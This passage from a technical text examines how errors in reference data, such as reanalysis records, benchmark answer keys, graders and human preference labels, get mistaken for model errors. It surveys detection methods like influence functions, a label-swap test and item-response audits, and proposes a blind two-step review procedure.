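Averaging many maps removes random mistakes in the reference only if the entries keep their signs when averaged. Suppose the reference for the second output is 0.4 too low in half the forecasts and 0.4 too high in the other half, and nothing else changes. The second entry of the squared-error map is then 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 in half the maps and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the rest. Their average is the correct value, 0.2. The average of their absolute values is 0.8, which is four times too large. The second input then again looks more important than the first, whose entry is 0.5.

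The same thing happens with squares. If $g_j$ is the correct entry for input $j$ and the false term averages zero, then

$$\text{average of } (\text{measured entry})^2 = g_j^2 + \text{variance of the false term}$$

In the example, this average is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. More forecasts make it more precise but don't bring it closer to 0.04.

Even signed averages are safe only if the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the model's sensitivities. A reference might be too low in storms and too high in calm weather, so that its mistakes average to zero. If the model's outputs respond more strongly to its inputs in storms, the false terms from storms will be larger than those from calm weather, and the two won't cancel.

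Perkan and colleagues also averaged magnitudes in their three-year maps for ConvCastNet. But those maps use absolute error, so mistakes in ERA5 affect them only by reversing signs, which could make the averages too large or too small.

### Mistakes that the model has learned

No kind of averaging removes a constant mistake in the reference. If the reference for the second output is always 0.4 too low, both the signed average and the average magnitude are 1.0. But the mistake can disappear from the map if developers also train the model on that reference.

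Suppose the model has learned to put its second output 0.4 too low because the records it was trained on have the same error. Its true residuals are now 0.5 and −0.4, but the measured ones are 0.5 and 0. The map should be (0.5, −0.8) but is (0.5, 0), so it shows zero for the input that matters most. A better model that got the second output right would have a measured residual of 0.4 there and would look worse.

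Neural weather models that learn from ERA5 and are scored against it can learn ERA5's regular mistakes, meaning those that a model can predict from its inputs. This leads to real errors that tend to be missing from the map, because the model and ERA5 are wrong in the same way. A model can't learn ERA5's random mistakes like this, except by memorising individual training cases, so they tend to appear on the map as errors that the model didn't make.

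### Fitting GraphCast's starting weather to ERA5

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients to find how much better GraphCast's forecasts could be with different starting weather. Their results also illustrate how hard it is to tell the model's errors from errors in the reanalysis.

They used a small version of GraphCast, with 36.7 million weights, trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, and made 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. Each forecast started from ERA5. The program compared it with ERA5 at every six-hour step, calculated the gradient of the squared error with respect to the starting weather, and changed the starting weather slightly to reduce the error, leaving the weights unchanged. (GraphCast takes two starting states, six hours apart, and the program changed both.) It did this 100 times for the first two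 days of the forecast, then lengthened the period by three days at a time, continuing from the improved starting weather, with fewer repetitions for periods of ten days or more.

At ten days, the altered starting states reduced the error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in each of the 732 cases. Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days for 61 of the starting dates. Those forecasts of 500 hPa height stayed useful for 27.5 days, compared with 8.5 days for ConvCastNet by the same measure. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting individual weather systems at about two weeks.

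Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search for starting states uses the record of the weather being predicted. The study shows that GraphCast can reproduce the following month's weather quite well from some starting states, but it doesn't provide a way to find those states in advance, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge.

These starting states may also not be closer to the real weather than ERA5 was. Suppose the original starting state is wrong by $d$, the model adds an error $m$ during the forecast, and the record used for scoring is wrong by $e$. For small errors, the measured residual is roughly

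$$J d + m - e$$

The search changes the starting state by some amount $\delta$ to make $J(d + \delta) + m - e$ as small as possible. The ideal correction is $\delta = -d$, but the search finds it only if $m - e$ is zero or no change to the starting state could offset it. Otherwise $\delta$ also includes whatever best cancels the model's errors and the mistakes in the later records, and the loss gives no way to separate that part from the ideal correction.

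The size of the changes doesn't settle the question either, because the typical temperature change about 1.5 km up was a third of a degree, about as large as the likely errors in a reanalysis.

If the changes were pure corrections, they should also help other good models. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the altered states to Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model with a different design. The benefit to Pangu-Weather peaked four days into the forecast, when the altered states reduced its error by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the changes mix real corrections with adjustments for GraphCast's own errors.

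This is more cautious than Vonich and Hakim's earlier conclusion in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), which applied the same test to a single heatwave. The two models improved by similar amounts, which suggested that model error was not an important part of the changes. The larger sample shows that the heatwave was an unusually favourable case.

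We can't infer from 21% against 62% that a third of the changes are real. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states, has no inputs for vertical wind or rain, and works on a finer grid, which required interpolation. These differences would reduce the benefit even if every change were a true correction. But Pangu-Weather was also trained on ERA5, so if the two models share some errors, a change that compensates for those errors will help both.

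Vonich and Hakim also repeated the search for twelve starting dates with a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, as both the starting state and the reference for scoring. The error fell by as much as before or slightly more. They take this as a sign that the improvement doesn't come from scoring GraphCast against ERA5, the reanalysis it learned from. That seems right, but the repeat doesn't resolve the main ambiguity. Any peculiarities of ERA5 that GraphCast has picked up count as model errors when MERRA-2 is the reference, and the search can compensate for those too.

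The best evidence that some of the changes correct real errors in ERA5 is that, averaged over the 732 cases, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Earlier research with weather balloons had found that ERA5 underestimates this circulation's flow towards the poles high in the atmosphere. But the loss compares the forecast with ERA5 at every step, and ERA5's circulation is presumably just as weak on the later days. A stronger circulation at the start could also reduce this loss because GraphCast's own circulation weakens during the forecast. Adding only the average change to all the starting states reduced the error by just 1% to 2%, so it explains little of the overall success.

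The search may also exploit quirks of the network, much as altering a few pixels can fool an image classifier. Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks try to increase the loss, while their search reduces it. This isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer also reduces a loss, measured against that answer. Their other arguments are better. Further searching made almost no difference in any season, and the average changes form large, physically sensible patterns, which random quirks would be unlikely to produce. They conclude that, because GraphCast learned from ERA5, it remains unclear how to separate GraphCast's biases from ERA5's errors.

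### Wrong keys among a model's failures

For language models, the reference standard is often an answer key or a program that tests the answer. When the key is wrong, a right answer counts as a failure, and as the model improves, wrong keys account for a larger share of its failures.

Suppose 3% of the keys in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong and the model answers 4% of questions incorrectly. Assume too that the model never reproduces a wrong key. It then fails all 30 questions with wrong keys, whatever it answers, and about 39 of the other 970. Of its 69 apparent failures, 44% come from faulty keys. With a share $w$ of wrong keys and a true error rate $q$, the general formula is

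$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)\,q}$$

| True error rate | Failures on wrong keys | Other failures | Share due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 97 | 24% |
| 4% | 30 | 39 | 44% |
| 1% | 30 | 10 | 76% |

A test that was good enough for a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for finding a strong model's mistakes. The measured failure rate also understates improvement. When the true error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.9% to 4.0%.

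Rankings based on the loss or its gradient make this worse. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" with 99% confidence, but the answer key has "no". The loss changes at a rate of 0.99 per unit of the model's internal score, whereas with a correct key the rate would be −0.01. For a real mistake made with 60% confidence, the rate is only 0.6. An auditor who checks the largest gradients first will therefore reach the faulty key before the mistake.

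The wrong key also spoils any attempt to trace the "error" to training data. The parameter gradient is the rate above times the gradient of the score, so the wrong key makes it 99 times as long and reverses its direction. This reversal changes the sign of every influence score for that answer. Training examples that helped the model learn the right answer then appear to have caused the failure, and a developer who removed them would damage the model.

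The assumption that the model never reproduces a wrong key is reasonable when the key is an arbitrary number, but it can fail if the model has seen the key in training or makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If the model in the example reproduced half of the wrong keys, wrong keys would cause only 15 of its 54 apparent failures, or 28%, but the test would also count 15 real mistakes as successes.

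### Faults in coding and mathematics benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark of 500 software repairs that Asgari and colleagues used to compare selection rules. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

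In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also check repairs of two other faults. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

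The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. But the faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, and if that model had failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would make up 86% of its failures.

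This also casts doubt on searches for hard tasks. Asgari and colleagues found about twice as many failures by choosing the tasks that a language model rated as hardest as by choosing tasks at random. Some of those extra failures may come from faulty tests, and finding them would help someone repair the benchmark but not the model.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a new parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that the models it examined had been trained on at least some of the tasks and solutions.

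OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew this advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because some broken tasks can still be passed.

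The scores confirm this. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public set, which leaves 144 failures, so even by the lower count they must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some tests were so lax that they accepted incomplete repairs, but the agent review named this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks. The models must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults, through luck, memory or a good guess at what the tests required. Lax tests also hide real failures, which an auditor won't find if she looks only at answers marked wrong.

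The largest corrections were in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had errors. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models scored higher on the corrected version but their ranking stayed much the same, apparently because the faulty problems had held them all back to a similar degree. Earlier comparisons between models therefore mostly hold, but that doesn't help someone who had studied one model's individual failures to see what it got wrong.

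### Faults in the grader

A correct answer key isn't enough if the program that grades answers against it makes mistakes. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had five models solve 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems from a dataset they had cleaned by hand. Two other models, Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, then graded the answers. Omni-Judge came with the original dataset.

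The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was faulty even after the cleaning. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. It once rejected a correct fraction because the answer key had simplified it differently. The mathematicians looked only at disagreements, so their check missed any answers that both graders misjudged in the same way.

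The size of these mistakes depended on which model wrote the answers. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Switching the grader to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place, whereas the faults in FrontierMath's problems left the ranking unchanged. With a grader like Omni-Judge, an auditor comparing two models' failures could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in ability.

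A better grader can also enforce a wrong answer key more strictly. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but others work too, such as 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to treat the key as correct and marked the answer wrong, while the weaker Omni-Judge accepted the answer.

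### Careless, biased and divided judges

When people supply the reference standard, a label may look wrong because someone was careless, because most annotators share a bias, or because people really disagree. These causes affect the gradients differently, and collecting more labels helps only with carelessness.

Suppose annotators accidentally record the opposite of what they prefer in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. If a share $q$ of people really prefer the first answer, the share of labels in its favour is

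$$\tilde q = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,q$$

With a flip rate of 20%, a real preference of 90% looks like 74%, while an even split still looks like an even split. A reward model that fits these labels will still rank the two answers in the first pair correctly, but it will underestimate the gap between them, at 1.05 instead of 2.20. The flips are random, but on average they pull every clear preference towards 50%, so they don't cancel out like zero-mean errors in a temperature record.

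Slips also make each judgement less informative. The information that one judgement carries about the gap is the square of the rate at which the choice probability changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the choice. Without slips, this is the factor $p(1-p)$ from the information matrix, where $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. With slips, the rate shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\epsilon$, and the information becomes

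$$\frac{(1-2\epsilon)^2\, p^2 (1-p)^2}{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}, \qquad \tilde p = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p$$

For an evenly matched pair, both $p$ and $\tilde p$ are 50%, so the information falls from 0.25 to $0.25 \times (1-2\epsilon)^2$. A flip rate of 20% leaves 0.6², or 36%, of the original information, so developers need about 2.8 times as many judgements to learn as much. For a pair with a real preference of 90%, the same flip rate leaves only 17%, and they need about six times as many. A rule for choosing comparisons that doesn't account for flipped judgements will therefore overvalue pairs with a clear winner.

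A mistaken label can also do more harm than a correct one does good, because a label moves the weights more the less probable the reward model rated it. If the model rightly gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred, a mistaken label moves the weights 2.7 times as far as a correct one, in the wrong direction.

More labels don't correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose the shorter of two answers is really better by half a point on the reward model's scale, but annotators tend to be impressed by length, which adds a full point to the longer one. About 62% of them will choose the longer answer. Asking ten thousand people instead of a hundred only measures that 62% more precisely. A reward model trained on these judgements learns the same bias, so it agrees with new judgements from similar people. Its average gradient on this pair is then close to zero, as with the weather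 model that had learned its reference's mistake, so the bias won't show up in either the gradient or the score on held-out judgements.

Shared tools can have a similar effect. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of language models in Icelandic. In one reading test question, the options were all supposed to be countries or similar places, but the correct answer, Turkey, appeared as the Icelandic word for the bird. The creators say experts translated the test without machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect the translators used machine translation for at least some items. If several translators used the same software, comparing their translations could miss the mistakes it introduced.

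Gradient methods can mistake real disagreement between people for model error. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% prefer a detailed one. A reward model that predicts exactly 60% is as good as it can be, but its average loss on this pair is 0.67, only slightly below the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%. Each new judgement also still moves the weights, so a ranking by loss or gradient size will keep such pairs near the top however many labels people provide. If developers replace the judgements with a majority vote, the reference standard records only the brief answer as correct, and an audit would count detailed answers written for the other 40% as mistakes.

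One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish carelessness from disagreement. If everyone prefers the same answer and 20% of labels are slips, the labels split 80/20, as they would if 20% of people preferred the other answer. Measuring how often annotators agree doesn't identify the cause either. In the Icelandic study, three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated samples of test items as valid, flawed or severely flawed. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest score was for a machine-translated test, where the raters disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Dismissing their labels as unreliable would have hidden their agreement that none of the sampled items was valid.

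## Telling a model's mistake from a mistake in the reference

A large loss shows that a model's prediction differs from the reference, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. People can find out by checking, and several methods are meant to help them find the labels most likely to be wrong. Errors in training labels are especially difficult to catch, because a model trained on a wrong label for long enough learns to predict it.

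### Why memorised labels stop standing out

Suppose a classifier is learning to tell cats from dogs, and one photo of a cat is labeled "dog". If the classifier assigns probability $p$ to a photo's label, the parameter gradient for that photo contains the factor $1-p$.

| Stage of training | Factor for the wrong label | Factor for a typical right label |
|---|---|---|
| Start ($p$ is 50% for both) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
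| General pattern learned (5% and 95%) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wrong label memorised (99% and 99.5%) | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At first the classifier guesses, so the wrong label doesn't stand out. It then learns what cats look like from the many correct labels, and the wrong label's factor becomes 19 times as large as that of a typical correct label. With further training, a large network fits the exceptions too. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, suggest that this is why the gradients of wrong labels fade near the end of training. By then, a blurry photo with the right label may well have a larger gradient than the mislabelled cat.

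Koh and Liang introduced the idea of ranking labels for inspection by self-influence in 2017. Self-influence, an example's estimated effect on its own loss, is their influence formula with the same example in both places:

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_z^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} g_z$$

A right label usually has support from similar examples, so removing it changes little, whereas a wrong label has to support itself.

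Koh and Liang flipped the spam labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression on the emails' words. They then simulated an inspector who worked down a ranking of the emails and corrected every flipped label. Over 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by loss or checking at random. But random flips are easier to find than the mistakes people make, and a logistic regression usually memorises less than a large neural network.

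### The label-swap test

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a preliminary paper, look for wrong labels that a network has already memorised. Their test ignores the size of the gradient and uses only how it is spread over the weights. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the parameter gradient for the image with its existing label, using some of the weights in the network's last four blocks.
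2. Take the absolute value of each entry and divide by their total. The result, which they call the *gradient allocation*, adds up to 1.
3. Average the allocations of all images with the same label, to get one average per class.
4. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the image's allocation, and recompute the allocation as if the image had that label.
5. For each of the two labels, calculate a margin, which is the allocation's similarity to that label's average minus its highest similarity to any other average. Flag the image if the new label has the larger margin.

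The second step removes the effect of memorisation on the gradient's size. A gradient of (0.6, −0.2, 0.2) and one a hundred times smaller have the same allocation, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

The pattern is informative because a layer's gradient is the product of the signals coming into the layer, which depend on the image, and the error signals coming back, which depend on the label. A cat image labelled "dog" combines a cat's incoming signals with a dog's error signals, so its allocation resembles neither class well. Suppose its similarity is 0.60 to the dog average and 0.65 to the cat average, so its margin as a dog is −0.05. If relabelling it as a cat changes these similarities to 0.55 and 0.90, its margin as a cat is 0.35, and the test flags the image.

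Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of small photos labeled by people, with 10 and 100 classes. In the versions below, about 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained an image network for 40 passes through the data, by which point it reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

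| Method | What it needs | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Final model | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Gradient norm | Final model | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| Self-influence | Final model | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| Label-swap test | Final model | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.967 | 0.925 |
| Loss after two passes | Early checkpoint | 0.980 | 0.932 |

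(Confident learning trains extra models on parts of the data and compares each label with the prediction of a model that hasn't seen it.)

The label-swap test is clearly the best choice for someone who has only the finished model. But the plain loss from a checkpoint after two passes did better than the test did on the finished model, so a developer who expects to audit training labels can save an early checkpoint and skip the more complicated method. A checkpoint can be too early, though. After two passes on photos of 101 kinds of food, the network still misclassified many photos that were correctly labeled, and the label-swap test flagged many of those as well.

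On CIFAR-10N, the test flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Because so many of the dataset's labels were wrong, about 16% of the unflagged ones were still wrong. The test did worse on mistakes that people make easily. In CIFAR-100N, it caught 28% of mistakes between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of other mistakes. On another set of photos, it caught at most 18% of the wrong labels on images that annotators disagreed about, and 39% on the rest.

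Results on text were much weaker. Across nine combinations of language model and classification task, the test averaged 0.72, while TracIn averaged 0.76 and other methods that use only the final model averaged 0.53 to 0.58. Once the models had memorised the labels, the test usually flagged only 1% to 12% of examples on tasks where about 40% of labels were wrong.

Developers also can't use the test as it stands on comparisons between two answers. The gradients for a comparison's two possible labels differ only in size and sign, and step 2 removes both differences, so swapping the label leaves the allocation unchanged. The same is true of any classification task with two labels, which may be why the test scored lower on the two-label text tasks (0.65 to 0.71) than on those with three or four labels (0.71 to 0.82).

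### Biased labels in preference data

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method that does work for comparisons. It estimates how each training comparison affects the reward model's loss on a *trusted set*, a small set of comparisons with carefully chosen labels. A training comparison is suspicious if it raises this loss.

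They tested this on 15,000 comparisons of helpful answers from Anthropic's dataset. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each version. The trusted set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The trusted set for sycophancy had 171 in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective.

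On the same scale as before, influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Methods based on the reward model's confidence, or on an example's distance from the trusted set, scored around 0.6. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence caught more of the flipped labels than either model, by 5% to 26%. Both models date from 2024, so a current one might do better.

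The researchers then applied the method to the original labels, without any planted mistakes. People reviewed the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful by influence and 100 random ones. They judged 47 of the first group to be mislabelled, against 13 of the second. This is good evidence that the ranking saves reviewers' time. But 38 of the 100 flagged comparisons had correct labels and another 15 were ties, which is a good reason not to delete flagged comparisons automatically.

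Each comparison gets its own influence score, so to find a biased annotator, a developer would have to combine the scores of everything that person labelled. This experiment didn't test that, because the planted flips didn't come from particular people.

### When the trusted set shares the bias

The trusted set can be small (50 comparisons were enough in these tests), but it has to suit the purpose. Min and colleagues selected short preferred answers because they already knew they were looking for a bias towards long ones. An unselected trusted set did worse, and a trusted set from a different dataset lowered the score to 0.62.

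A trusted set with the same bias as the training data can hide the problem completely. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. Careful judges would prefer the longer answer in 50% of comparisons, but annotators are impressed by length and choose it in 60%, so the model learns to predict 60%. The average gradient on the trusted set is proportional to the difference between the model's prediction and the share of trusted labels that favour the longer answer, so it is zero if that share is also 60%.

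| Trusted labels that favour the longer answer | Training labels that look harmful |
|---|---|
| 50% (unbiased) | Those that favour the longer answer |
| 60% (same bias) | None |
| 70% (stronger bias) | Those that favour the shorter answer |

If the reference set has the same bias as the training labels, the gradient and every influence score are zero. If its bias is stronger, the method flags the labels of people who resisted the bias, and removing those labels would make the reward model worse. Even with an unbiased reference set, the method only identifies the group of labels that contains the mistakes. For every 100 comparisons, 60 labels favour the longer answer, and 50 of those are correct.

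Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, who labels 8,218. Using influence to adjust how Bob weighs qualities such as correctness and verbosity raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. The procedure moves Bob towards Alice whether or not she is right, so if Alice overvalues length, Bob will learn to do the same. The best protection is probably to have different people build the trusted set, with more time per item and access to sources, and to have a second group relabel part of it.

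### Comparing the answers of many models

Someone without access to a model's weights can look for bad labels by comparing many models' answers. Stronger models should choose a correct reference answer more often than weaker ones do, so a reference answer that they choose less often may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026) used this approach in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, with 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can pick the better answer.

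They borrow a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model chooses the reference answer:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability is $c$ for very weak models and $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items that fit the overall ranking. They then fit the curve to each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flag the item if the second curve fits better.

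This method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them were mislabelled or had no single best answer. For one item, the reference answer was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten best models rejected the reference was nearly as good, at 91.5%.

These percentages rely on GPT-5.4's judgment of which items were faulty, not on people's. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and the ranking hardly changed, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. The method can also mistake a correct answer key for a wrong one when a question has a tempting wrong answer. It flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers experts had checked. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger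 ones settled on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key.

The audit also needs a wide range of models. Precision among the top 100 items stayed at 97% with half of the models but fell to 71% with only seven. The audit caught about 710 faulty items but missed roughly 550, which were about 3% of the items it didn't flag.

### Asking again and using a second reference

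Having some people judge the same pair of answers twice can separate carelessness from real disagreement. Suppose labels on a pair split 80/20. If careless mistakes explain the split, a person who judges the pair again will match her first choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the disagreement is real, she will nearly always repeat her choice. The second judgement should come late enough that she doesn't remember the first.

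Judgements from different people help when their mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is wrong on 10% of two-way choices, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%.

A second reference helps in a similar way. If two references contain mistakes $e_1$ and $e_2$, the model's residuals against them differ by

$$(r - e_1) - (r - e_2) = e_2 - e_1$$

The model's own error, $r$, cancels, so any difference must come from the references. The difference doesn't show which reference is wrong, and a mistake they share also cancels.

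Researchers can estimate the typical error of each of three sources if the sources' errors are independent and average zero. Geoscientists call this method *triple collocation*. Suppose the average squared difference is 1.0 between a forecast and a reanalysis, 1.3 between the forecast and weather stations, and 0.5 between the reanalysis and the stations. Each figure is the sum of the error variances of the two sources compared, so the reanalysis has an error variance of (1.0 + 0.5 − 1.3)/2 = 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.9 for the forecast and 0.4 for the stations.

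Sources with independent errors are hard to find. A neural forecaster trained on ERA5 may share its errors, which would make ERA5 look more accurate than it is, and the stations must be ones whose data didn't go into ERA5. Vonich and Hakim's checks with MERRA-2 and Pangu-Weather had the same problem. The method also gives only average errors, so it can't show which source was wrong on a particular day.

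### A two-step check

None of these methods shows by itself that a label is wrong, so people should use the flags only to choose which examples to review. A sensible procedure would have two steps.

First, judges answer each flagged item without seeing the existing label, the model's answer or the reason for the check. For a comparison, they have to see both answers, but in random order and without the reward model's scores. At least two judges work separately, and a third joins if they disagree.

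Second, a reviewer with relevant expertise compares the judges' answer with the label and the model's output. This reviewer can see everything, including sources and the judges' reasons.

| Judges' answer | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label but not the model | Model's mistake | Keep the label and study the failure |
| Matches the model but not the label | Wrong label | Confirm, then correct the label |
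| Matches neither | Faulty question, or both wrong | Rewrite or remove the question |
| Matches both | False alarm | Keep the label |
| Judges remain divided | Ambiguity or real disagreement | Record the split |

Hiding the label matters because a proposed answer can sway a judge. In their audit, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the reference answer along with arguments for and against it. When they reviewed the most suspicious items themselves, they found the model had sometimes favored the arguments for the reference when "no single best answer" would have been more accurate. People may be swayed in the same way, particularly if they assume the label came from an expert.

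Blind judging takes longer because the judges have to work out the answer themselves, and few people can do that for a research-level mathematics problem. A reasonable compromise is to show the label and the model's answer side by side in random order, without saying which is which, and to allow "neither" and "both" as verdicts.

### Checking labels that nobody suspects

The items sent to the judges should also include a random sample of unflagged ones. Suppose a detector flags 500 of a dataset's 10,000 labels, and the two-step check finds that 400 of those are wrong. If a random 300 of the other 9,500 contain 9 wrong labels, about 285 wrong labels remain, give or take 95 or so. By this estimate, nearly 7% of the original labels were wrong, rather than the 4% found by checking only flagged labels, and the detector found fewer than 60% of the mistakes.

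The random items also help keep the judging blind, because judges who know that every item is suspicious may expect mistakes. The random items need the second step as much as the flagged items do. If the majority of judges is wrong on 2.8% of items, about 8 correct labels in the sample of 300 will look wrong, nearly as many as the 9 labels that are actually wrong.

Checking only a model's apparent failures can make its score less accurate. In the earlier example where the model reproduced half of the wrong keys, 15 of its 54 apparent failures were due to wrong keys, but another 15 real mistakes counted as successes because they matched wrong keys, so the true number of failures was also 54. An auditor who corrects only the keys that counted against the model will report 39 failures, which is 15 too few.

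Judging takes most of the time. The label-swap test takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images on one graphics processor, and Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to process 100,000 comparisons. If a judgement takes five minutes and two judges disagree on 18% of items, as they would if each erred independently 10% of the time, the 800 items in the example need about 145 hours of judging. Checking all 10,000 would take about 1,800 hours. Targeting also helps people find more mistakes per hour. In the human review by Min and colleagues, people checked about two flagged comparisons for each mislabelled one they found, compared with nearly eight when the comparisons were chosen at random.

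### Hard and minority cases

Deleting every flagged item avoids most of this work and sometimes succeeds. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged images from CIFAR-10N and retrained, accuracy on a clean test set rose from 72% to 89%. Removing the same number of random images from their datasets changed accuracy by less than two points.

But 40% of those labels were wrong. Dang and colleagues planted mistakes in at most 20% of labels in two text datasets, then removed the 20% of examples that each method ranked as most suspicious. On web search snippets with random mistakes, removing examples by influence lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.2%, and removing them by the cosine similarity of gradients lowered it to 73.8%. On film reviews with the same kind of mistake, every method improved accuracy slightly. Dang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes can discourage overfitting. More simply,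 the methods may have removed too many good examples. If 10% of labels are wrong and 20% of examples are deleted, at least half of the deleted examples had correct labels.

The good examples they lose are probably unusual ones, which can have a high self-influence even when their labels are correct. The label-swap test compares each image with the average for its class, and that average is unreliable for a rare class. On CIFAR-100N, the test scored at most 0.80 with about five images per class, well below its score with 50.

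Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm that deleting flagged examples does to a small group. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the data, and deletion removes 40% of its correct examples along with most of the real mistakes elsewhere. If accuracy for the group falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only one point, which the gain from removing the mistakes can easily hide. Developers should therefore compare each group's results before and after any deletion, and check what share of each group's examples the detector flags.

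After the two-step check, correcting a label is usually better than deleting the example. When people really disagree on a comparison, the developer can keep all the judgements, so that the reward model learns the split and not just the majority's choice. Land and Bikel argue that ambiguous comparisons may be acceptable in training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor benchmark items, because a benchmark treats each label as the truth.
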